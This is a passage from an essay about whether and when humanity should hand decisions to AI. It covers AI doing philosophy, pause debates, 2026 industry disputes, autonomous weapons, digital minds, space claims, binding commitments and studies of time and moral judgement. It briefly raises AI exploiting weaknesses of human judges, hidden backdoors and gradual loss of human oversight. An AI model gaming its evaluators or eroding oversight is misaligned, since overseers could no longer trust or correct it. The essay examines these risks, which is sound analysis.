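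Adelstein and Moorhouse discuss several forms handoff could take. Voters might elect an AI ("President Claude"), or legislatures might give political rights to digital minds. Or people might never decide at all, and rely on AI a little more each year until they no longer run anything important. The last route is the easiest under competition, because a company or army that lets AI decide can act faster than one that waits for a person. It also gives people the least chance to ask whether the AI has good values.

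They also consider whether people should be able to take back control. A reversible handoff is safer if the AI is wrong, but people might also end it because the AI told them something true that they did not want to hear. A permanent handoff avoids that problem, but it commits people to an irreversible choice about ethics before they know whether AI is good at ethics. Anyone who supports handoff because people need more time to think therefore has a strong reason to keep it reversible.

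Another choice is whether to tell the AI to do what is objectively good or what people would want after long reflection. Adelstein leans towards the objective good and expects the two to converge. If they did not, his AI would do things that people would still reject however long they reflected. Christiano also expects people to hand over responsibility to AI eventually, but only when its behaviour no longer seems crazy to them, which he thinks will be long after they first build it.

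### How AI could learn philosophy

Handoff is a good idea only if AI can reason well about ethics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they cannot, he thinks AI will probably get closer to those answers than humans do. He does not predict when anyone might build such systems.

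He has several reasons for optimism. Philosophy does not require laboratories, so slow experiments would not hold AI back. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they still learned some philosophy, and developers who aim directly at clear thinking should do better. Very capable AI systems could also invent new training methods.

One objection is that a being without feelings might be unable to see what is bad about pain. Adelstein replies that AI would pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that if this were not enough, people should create conscious AI to do moral reflection. His backup plan would require people to decide what they may do to a conscious AI before it had advised them on that question.

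The main obstacle is the lack of feedback. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its proofs, but they have no known set of correct answers for ethics. Adelstein considers whether general reasoning ability would automatically make a superintelligent AI good at philosophy. He isn't sure, because reasoning might only make the AI's beliefs consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be built on a bad starting point.

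He therefore proposes an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could train an AI that was somewhat better than they were. Each generation of AI would then judge the next. At every step, the judges would reward good reasoning whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could build several ladders independently and trust the conclusions that they all reached.

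A mistake at any step could spoil the ones above it. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of producing better philosophy, and otherwise produces something that only looks better, the chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake is about 60 per cent. Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Adelstein concedes that separate ladders might never converge, because the ideal Kantian, who puts duty first, may be just as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, who puts welfare first.

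The plan he finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman, who co-developed the Armstrong race model. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might give more weight to simple general theories. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about ethics.

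This would exclude systems that reason badly about everything. But two systems could be equally good at forecasting elections and still disagree about whether it is good to create extra happy people. Adelstein admits that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which a forecasting record would not reveal. He would combine the views of several systems to reduce the damage from any one system's quirks.

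Current models fall well short of all this. Adelstein rates their philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. The models also do not seem to converge much with each other. One participant in an online discussion asked Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to propose ethical frameworks, and reported that Grok was absolutist about seeking the truth while Claude was cautious about causing harm. The trial was informal, but the result is roughly what one would expect when competing companies train their models to have different characters.

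### Judgement without an answer key

Dai's main objection to relying on AI for philosophy is that its philosophical skill will lag behind its skill in fields where developers can check the answers. In 2019 he blamed the market, which pays more for technical ability. More recently he has stressed that we have no test of progress in philosophy except human judgement, and that an AI may find it easier to exploit the weaknesses of human judges than to make real progress. He says researchers who use one model to grade another during training constantly run into a similar problem. If he is right, Adelstein's ladder could go wrong on the first step.

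Dai also notes that philosophy might speed up more than science because philosophers mostly do not have to wait for experiments. Adelstein makes the same point. However, faster philosophy is useful only if someone can tell the good arguments from the bad ones.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill, how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton then kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimate that another human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time.

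The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it in about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60 per cent, where random guessing would average 46. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, so the best of several models could reach 60 per cent by luck. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some that lead on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

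The test may underrate the models. Fable 5 scored higher (69 per cent) on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. But more time might have improved the researchers' judgements too, so the gap might not have narrowed.

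These results support Dai's view that judgement can lag behind other skills. They also count against the ladder, which requires each generation of AI to recognise work that is better than its own. In this experiment, an older model wrote the proposals, and newer, more capable models could barely tell which ones the experts preferred.

It is less clear how much this tells us about ethics. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts because nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful research. Someone could eventually test the proposals by carrying them out, but no experiment will show who was right about the moral status of software. Agreement with experts is also a worse standard in ethics, since a model that agreed perfectly with the moral experts of Aristotle's time would have defended slavery. So the low scores are a reason not to trust today's models with moral decisions,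 but high scores on a similar test of ethics would not be enough reason to trust them.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. AI could probably help people with such errors long before anyone could trust it to make the final decision.

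### What to do if there is no pause

Dai's first choice is still a long pause, combined with an effort to enhance human intelligence. In an online discussion with William MacAskill, he said that at least one major problem would probably remain unsolved without a pause of perhaps several decades, even if AI never seized power. For example, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. AI may also favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists. Dai feared that people who built careers on solving these problems quickly would become overconfident in their solutions and make it harder to build support for a pause.

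MacAskill also wants to slow the intelligence explosion, and particularly to pause when AI reaches human level. But he thinks the first bit of extra time does the most good. If the benefit of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of its length, then stretching the explosion from six months to a year helps as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He suspects that returns diminish even faster, partly because a short delay would keep people from being taken by surprise.

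Dai replied that time can become more valuable when several problems all need solving. He offered a formula in which the chance of solving one problem after a pause of length *x* is *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). If there are four such problems and success on one does not affect the others, the chance of solving all four is *f*(*x*)⁴. With *x* in years, the formula gives:

| Length of the pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
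|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

If there is only one problem to solve, the first year of the pause does the most good. If there are four, the first year raises the chance of solving them all by about two percentage points, and the eleventh raises it by about three. Dai added that later years might be worth more because each new generation of enhanced humans could speed up the work, and because humanity might eventually learn enough to make a much better decision about AI as a whole. However, in his formula, solving three problems out of four is worth nothing. MacAskill's argument is stronger if partial success is worth a lot, as it would be if people prevented tyranny but never understood consciousness.

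MacAskill also described ways to prepare that do not depend on a slowdown. Developers could work now to make AI useful on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would be. Governments could arrange for the most important decision-makers to hear the results, and companies could agree to build AI that obeys the law and to check models for hidden backdoors. Dai asked what would happen if leaders could not, or should not, trust the results.

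Another participant, who was considering funding work on AI and philosophy, questioned both of them. He asked MacAskill whether he saw AI philosophy as a risky second best to a pause, thought aligned AI was unlikely to corrupt human values, or preferred to hand the big questions to AI entirely. In support of handing them over, the participant observed that without AI judgement, the decisions would usually be made by political leaders in a hurry rather than by the best philosophers with unlimited time. This is a good reason to want AI advice, even from a system no better than a competent human philosopher.

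He asked Dai how he would spend a billion dollars on AI labour if no pause came. Dai said it would depend on what the AI was good at, but he had come to think humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so he might start with strategic advice and first ask the AI what questions he should be asking. Strategic advice is somewhat easier to check than moral advice, because some of its predictions will prove right or wrong within months. But Dai pointed out that leaders and the public might not think to ask such questions, or might not believe the answers.

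AI systems might also give different people very different answers. Dai wondered what answers about philosophy Elon Musk gets from Grok, which his company makes. If each leader consults a system trained to suit that leader, a thousand years' worth of machine philosophy could leave the leaders disagreeing more than before.

### The dispute of November 2026

The question of handoff became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In the published version, *The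 Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he predicts that governments will make much of their AI policy during a series of overlapping emergencies.

An AI developer quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) fits Ball's description. He told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and thought it was better than everyone dying. Someone who believes this has little reason to spend time considering whether handoff is right.

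*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, where it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. But statistics on how often cars crash cannot show whose life a car ought to put at risk when a crash is unavoidable, and the biggest moral decisions are more like that question.

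Rival executives objected to the idea of handing society over to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes even when this is less efficient. Axios stood by its reporting.

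Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). These men's statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do, because they all sell competing products to a public that is increasingly hostile to AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier.

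OpenAI went a little further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman say that human control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Limiting capability this way would be a form of slowing down, and a company that did it alone would face the usual problem of competing with rivals that had not.

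Amodei's distinction rules out Adelstein's proposal, but it leaves a large gap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. In February, the month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Such a weapon decides whom to kill, even though it performs a task and does not govern anyone.

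## Which choices cannot be undone, and whether they can wait

Whether a choice can wait depends on what moral question it raises, who is competing over it, what sets the deadline and how hard it would be to reverse. People who say that rivals will never wait tend to be thinking of weapons, while those who say that almost nothing is lost by waiting usually have distant galaxies in mind. Both groups could be right about their own example.

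### Weapons that choose their own targets

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. The weapon's sensors search for anything that matches a general description, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

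Such a weapon need not use AI. Landmines and some systems that shoot down incoming missiles fit the definition. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under the watch of a person who can call off the attack.

The moral dispute is mainly about going further. The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people directly, and to limit how armies use the rest. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control. Supporters reply that a machine never tires or acts out of revenge, and that developers can train it to avoid civilians, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. If they are right, a ban could also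 lead to innocent deaths. But whether it is lawful to shoot someone can depend on details that a general description misses. For example, a heat sensor gives much the same reading for a soldier just before and just after he drops his rifle and surrenders.

The military case for speed is strongest where a person cannot take part in time. War on the Rocks cites jamming and a shortage of human operators as reasons armies need autonomy. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot has to choose a target itself or return to base.

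*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to some time-critical defences. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres in five seconds, so a ship under missile attack may not have that long to spare. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in the same time, and if its target is a parked truck, it can usually wait.

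Even a short window for each decision can add up to a long delay when one person supervises many weapons. If 100 drones need a decision at the same moment and the operator spends five seconds on each, the last drone waits more than eight minutes. In five seconds the operator can press a button but can rarely find out whether a targeted truck belongs to a farmer.

Governments took a small step towards common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one, but the convention works by consensus, so the United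 States and Russia could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

Nine days later, the Pentagon set itself a deadline 15 months before the experts' mandate ends. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Creating a command produces careers, contracts and war plans that a later treaty might threaten, even though it does not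 commit the US to letting machines kill without a human decision.

The war in Ukraine suggests that talks about weapons have little influence once an army is fighting for survival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds that years of such talks did little to restrain either side's use of drones. But it also reports that Ukraine's stated policy keeps the final decision with a person, and that no weapon able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target by itself had appeared by the end of 2025. Even under extreme pressure, armies did not immediately abandon human control, though technical limits may explain this just as well as conscience.

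### The standing of digital minds

The moral question is whether people can wrong an AI system and, if so, what they owe it. Protecting AI systems costs money, so it affects competition among the companies that sell AI labour and among the countries that depend on it.

The public positions of 2026, from Adelstein's case for handoff to the AI executives' defence of human control, are mostly about political power, and none settles whether an AI can suffer. Someone could refuse AI systems any say in government and still want to protect them from cruelty, as most people do with animals.

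Giving digital minds the vote would be very hard to undo. Suppose they start as 1 per cent of the electorate and multiply 25-fold a year, the growth rate for AI systems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, while the number of human voters stays the same. They would be a majority in about 17 months, so a review after ten years would come far too late. By then, people could remove the new voters only by force, and if digital minds matter morally, that would be a terrible wrong.

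Refusing all protection may be hard to reverse for a different reason. Businesses would come to depend on unpaid digital workers, and their owners would resist any change. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Emancipation might be far more expensive in an economy that ran mostly on digital labour.

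Some of the harm would also be permanent. If AI systems can suffer, a later law cannot undo suffering that has already happened. Deletion may be less final, because a company could keep copies of the systems it retires. Storage is cheap compared with training a model, and it would let people later restore a system they decided had mattered.

Permanent political rights for AI systems can wait, because no company or country falls behind by leaving them undecided for a few years. The case for acting soon is stronger for basic protection. If current or near-future systems can suffer, each year of delay adds victims. If they cannot, a modest rule against apparently cruel treatment would cost some money, but a legislature could repeal it. Limiting the number of possibly sentient systems would also help keep the later choice about political rights open, but it would cost companies much more.

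### Stars and interstellar probes

Anyone who claims resources in space has to decide who is entitled to them and what they are for. Some people might want to leave other star systems empty, while others might want to fill them with happy digital minds. The competitors are countries and companies that can reach space, and eventually their AI systems. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

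In 2021, a commenter on Paul Christiano's essay about decoupling worried that efficient competitors would settle space as fast as possible and that some ships would permanently lose the ability to communicate with one another. Christiano thought there would be plenty of time for fast-thinking minds to make their bargains first, because they would live through an "absurdly long" period before anyone left the solar system.

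The commenter replied that this was true of minds running at computer speed but perhaps not of biological humans. With mature technology, people might know how to build a very fast probe and have no reason to spend centuries preparing to launch it. Christiano agreed that ships fast enough to matter could leave around the time of the intelligence explosion rather than decades later. He still expected strong global coordination before settlement began, but did not know whether people would pause long enough for human deliberation to matter. So ordinary human discussion probably could not finish before the first launch unless somebody delayed the launch.

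Christiano guessed that early speed would matter mainly for nearby stars, and only if the first to arrive became the owner. Simple arithmetic supports this guess. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star system. A rival that starts 20 years later has to fly almost twice as fast to arrive first. For a star 1,000 light years away, the rival needs to fly only 0.2 per cent faster. A head start therefore decides who gets the nearest stars but matters little further out, unless everyone already flies at the highest speed physics allows, in which case the later ship never catches up.

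One proposal is a temporary ban on permanent claims and on probes that could found settlements. By Christiano's estimate of the effect of delay, a 20-year ban would reduce the future's value by one part in 50 million. The ban could still allow telescopes and small research probes that cannot build anything. Its weakness is that someone could defy it and launch anyway.

Launching a probe may be reversible, because a radio signal travels faster than any ship. If the probe flies at half the speed of light, a recall order sent 20 years after launch would reach it 20 years later. This works only if the probe still responds to commands and its owner still wants it back. A recall would probably fail once the probe had built an industrial society that could defend itself.

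The problem gets worse if attack turns out to be as easy as defence, because rivals might fight wars that destroy the resources they want. Christiano thought this was perhaps the most likely reason people would need to settle everything in advance. But he doubted that they would understand space well enough to agree directly on who gets what. He found it easier to imagine them agreeing on a process for deciding, one flexible enough to cope with surprises. He was much more worried about destructive technologies that would require coordination long before anyone left the solar system.

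### Promises that nobody can break

An AI system could carry out a promise or a threat after the person who made it had changed their mind or died. The moral question is whether people may bind their later selves, or their descendants, to what they believe now.

Christiano expected people to lose a fifth of the future's value through bad deliberation, and he attributed half of that loss to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thought most of this half came from people's ability to make a poor view permanent, and called it one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He proposed "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment. He considered totalitarianism a small part of the danger, although people usually discuss it in connection with dictators, and he was not sure that a global democracy would do better. His restrictions would therefore have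 to apply to majorities, churches and private citizens as well as tyrants.

States might want such commitments because they can make a threat believable. The Lowy Institute describes a version of the Cuban missile crisis, imagined by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow knows this, only Moscow can start the war, and it may turn its ships back. But the Soviets might think the Americans are bluffing, or the American ships might fire by accident. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it as an example of automating nuclear launch decisions, and adds that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

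A country has reason to hurry to commit first only if it is nearly certain that its rival has not already done so. Suppose two countries are quarrelling over something worth 10. If both stay flexible, they get 5 each. If only one has bound itself to fight, it gets all 10 because the other gives way. If both have secretly bound themselves, they fight and each loses 100. When the chance that the rival has already committed is *q*, committing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − *q*), so committing is better only if *q* is below about 5 per cent. If both countries are nearly certain of being first, they could both commit and destroy each other.

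Movements compete for followers in a similar way. Suppose one movement loses 5 per cent of its member families each year because people change their minds, and another loses only 1 per cent because its members use AI to shield themselves from opposing arguments. If neither recruits anyone, after 50 years the first has 8 per cent of its families left and the second 61 per cent. The second would then have more influence even if its ideas were worse.

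A permanent commitment is the only one of these five choices that is meant to be irreversible. Banning all permanent commitments would also ban useful ones, such as a treaty that prevents the winner of a race from cheating the loser. A better rule might allow binding promises about conduct that last for a limited time and can end early if every party agrees, but forbid devices that protect a belief from all future argument. Obeying the ban on these devices would not cause a state to lose any battle, though a movement might lose some of the members who had heard opposing arguments.

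Politics can also make a commitment permanent when no engineer intended it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders who program tougher defence policies into their drone fleets to look strong during negotiations. When they later want to relax the policies, doing so is technically difficult and makes them look weak to their own voters. The story ends in a war that kills almost everyone. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but voters already punish leaders for backing down on matters that don't involve AI.

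### The values of widely used AI systems

Companies must decide what an AI should do when honesty, obedience and avoiding harm conflict, because a model without instructions for such conflicts will still do something when one arises. They have to decide before the next release, since a company that waited for philosophers to agree would never release anything.

Large customers also put pressure on the answer. The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and rejects ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also gives officials 90 days to create benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which will then be a main criterion for buying one. That is a short time to decide what counts as an objective answer to a moral question.

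At present, these decisions are easy to revise because a company can retrain or replace a model. The memorandum calls for systems whose components officials can swap quickly. If an army can replace a model every month, it can also replace one whose values turn out to be bad.

The values trained into AI may become harder to change as people and machines come to rely on them. If each model helps to train and judge the next, a preference can pass from one generation to its successors even when no engineer chooses to keep it. Someone who has asked the same AI for moral advice since childhood will probably judge its replacement by standards learned from the original, so the replacement may seem wrong simply because it is different. Companies could slow this process by publishing the values they train for, keeping old models for comparison and asking people who do not use the system to help judge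 it. It would also help if people did not all take advice from the same model.

### Real deadlines and invented ones

| Choice | Moral question | Who is competing | What sets the deadline | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that kill without a human decision | May a machine decide to kill? | Armed forces | Combat in some cases, official targets in others | Rules can change, but deaths are permanent |
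| Standing of digital minds | Can people wrong an AI, and should it vote? | Companies and countries that use AI labour | Possible suffering now; none for votes | Hard either way once numbers or profits are large |
| Claims in space | Who should own it, and for what purpose? | Countries and companies able to launch | The first probe that can found a settlement | Possible in flight, perhaps impossible after settlement |
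| Permanent commitments | May people bind their descendants or later selves? | States and movements | The advantage of committing first | Impossible if the device works |
| Values of AI systems | What should AI do when its principles conflict? | AI companies | The next release | Easy now, harder with reliance |

A competitive deadline is real if delaying the choice would give a rival a lasting advantage. A navy that refuses to automate its missile defences could lose its ships, Ukraine cannot postpone decisions about drones until the war is over, and an AI company has to choose some values for its next model. These decisions can't wait, but they can be limited. The navy can automate its defence against missiles without automating attacks on people, and the company can treat the values it chooses as provisional.

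Competition doesn't justify rushing to give digital minds a permanent vote, claim a distant galaxy or lock in a belief so that no argument can change it, because no rival gains much if people wait another ten years. Sending probes to the nearest stars is an intermediate case, because there is no deadline yet but one could arise suddenly.

Some military deadlines are also less firm than they look. The Pentagon itself set the October 2027 date for its new command. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that the US military has to get through before it can adopt AI widely, using autonomous drones as the example. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wants the military to move faster but calls it a fallacy to blame ethics for the delay. It blames rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and a culture that resists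 change. If that is right, the military would gain little speed by dropping a moral limit and could move faster by fixing its purchasing.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the companies offering AI tools may have exaggerated the threats that make armies want them, and that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. This is more plausible for a procurement target in Washington than for the front line in Ukraine. Whether the deadline for a weapon is real can vary from place to place, so a general appeal to competition is not enough to justify hurrying.

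### Are any of these choices truly irreversible?

A sceptic can point out that people have reversed many choices that once looked permanent. Armies used landmines for decades before most countries banned them. Legislatures repeal laws, companies withdraw bad models, and a machine built to enforce a promise for ever would stop working without electricity and spare parts. If AI makes later generations far richer and more capable, they may be able to reverse things that we can't. On this view, most choices called irreversible are just hard to reverse, and people should worry more about failing to correct mistakes than about making them.

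This is a good reason to doubt claims that a choice is irreversible. The argument is strong for the present values of AI systems and for most laws about weapons, but weaker for suffering, death and settled star systems. A commitment meant to be permanent has failed if people can easily escape it.

The landmine ban is also only partly reassuring, because it came after the weapon had killed and maimed many people. The ICRC observes that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, and cites the 1868 agreement on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. Countries can leave the landmine ban, too. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

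The strongest reply to the sceptic is that people can lose the ability to reverse a choice without deciding to give it up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how this could happen in an army. Commanders replace human operators with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper. Operations become more complex and opaque, until people can no longer oversee them effectively. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and a commander could reverse any one of them the following week.

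Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, similarly expects machines to take over decisions in large-scale war. In his 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises his view as being that competition pushes militaries towards this whether or not they want it. She recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who received a warning of five American missiles and judged it false because a real attack would have involved many more. An army that gradually removes people from its decisions may never explicitly consider whether it still needs someone to make that kind of judgment.

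A Russian drone strike in July 2026 shows how small one of these steps can be. Asia Times, citing The New York Times, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. As it approached, an AI system chose exactly what to hit, probably some propane tanks. Three civilians died. Since the operators chose only the station, it is hard to say whether a human made the decision to kill. Operators of later versions might choose only a street, and eventually only a town, and leave the AI to pick the target.

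Skills also disappear gradually. If a tenth of an army's remaining experienced operators leave each year and AI replaces them, only 35 per cent of the original group are left after ten years and 12 per cent after 20. The army could still make a rule restoring human control, but too few people would know how to exercise it. Training new operators could take years, and a rival that had kept its machines would have the advantage throughout. Judges, civil servants or moral philosophers could lose their skills in a similar way if they got used to letting AI do the difficult part of their work.

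This may happen without any single large decision that a government could delay. A government could instead check regularly whether it can still do without AI, for example by running a military exercise or a ministry for a week with the AI switched off. To pass, it would have to keep paying people for work that AI does better, which is the kind of expense that competitors cut first.

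## Whether more time leads to better moral judgement

Every proposal for postponement assumes that people judge better after a delay. Psychologists have tested a small part of this assumption by hurrying some people through moral questions and making others wait.

### Seconds and minutes

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave ten short dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel. In one, an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless someone throws a passenger overboard. About half the students had at most eight seconds to say whether the act was right, and the others had to think for three minutes first. The delay mattered only in dilemmas where saving many people meant deliberately using force against one innocent person. In those, hurried students rejected the act 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for students who had waited. In a second experiment, 80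 students set their own pace, but half were told to answer intuitively and half to think it over. Their rejection rates were close to those in the first experiment, at 50 and 32 per cent respectively.

This fits a theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which people have a fast emotional reaction against harming the victim but can override it by reasoning more slowly about the number of lives saved. Another of Suter and Hertwig's results fits less well, because a further 34 students who spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively also rejected the act 31 per cent of the time. The researchers suggested that these students had been thinking unconsciously. Perhaps the first impulse fades after three minutes, whether or not people use the time to think.

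Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, who judged four dilemmas either within 35 seconds or after waiting at least that long. The hurried group approved of sacrificing one person 48.6 per cent of the time and the other group 45.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the best-known dilemma, 25 per cent of the hurried group approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, compared with 15 per cent of those who had waited. This effect was in the opposite direction to the one in Basel.

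*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies limited people's time, while others tired them, distracted them or told them to think carefully. People with more opportunity to think were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but only by 0.06 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with more opportunity to think would be the more willing about 52 per cent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Rehren adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was larger among students and in Europe, which may help explain the Basel result, although Greene's theory does not predict either pattern.

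Even a large effect would not have shown that time improves moral judgement. Philosophers still disagree about whether to throw the passenger overboard, so the experimenters had no agreed right answer to check people's answers against.

### Haste and generosity

Generosity is better than greed on most moral views, so experiments on cooperation partly avoid this problem. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people were more generous when they had to decide quickly. In their game, four players each receive a small sum and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing. If Rand and his colleagues were right, extra time would let people talk themselves out of being generous.

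Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, using a method and analysis they had committed to in advance. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than players who had to wait. In the original data, the players who had to decide quickly gave 8.6 points more.

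The replication also showed how the original finding could have arisen. Two-thirds of the hurried players missed the ten-second deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who had broken the time rules, as the original researchers had done, the hurried group gave ten points more than the other group. But the exclusions left mostly naturally quick people in the hurried group, and quick people tend to give more even without time pressure, so the gap could have come from who remained in the group rather than from hurrying them.

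*Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that haste made people cooperate more in an experiment designed to avoid the problem of missed deadlines. Across 82 cooperation experiments with 29,315 people, however, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by only about two percentage points on average. Without the six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion, the effect was about one point and not statistically significant.

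Haste may affect what people say more than what they would do. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 150 people recruited at a Chinese university to imagine being busy with something important when someone else was in danger. They chose to help more often when they had three seconds or less to decide, but because the emergency was imaginary, helping required no sacrifice. In *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, researchers randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer quickly or slowly a questionnaire measuring how much people give answers that make them look good. The fast group gave more of these answers.

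What people think about during a pause may matter more than how long it lasts. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, let players pay to punish partners who had refused to cooperate with them. Cooperative players punished these partners less often under time pressure and more often after a pause for thought. In a final experiment, players told to think about their own interests during the pause punished less than those told to think about fairness. A government might likewise be no wiser after a five-year moratorium if it spent the time planning how to win afterwards.

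### From three minutes to ten years

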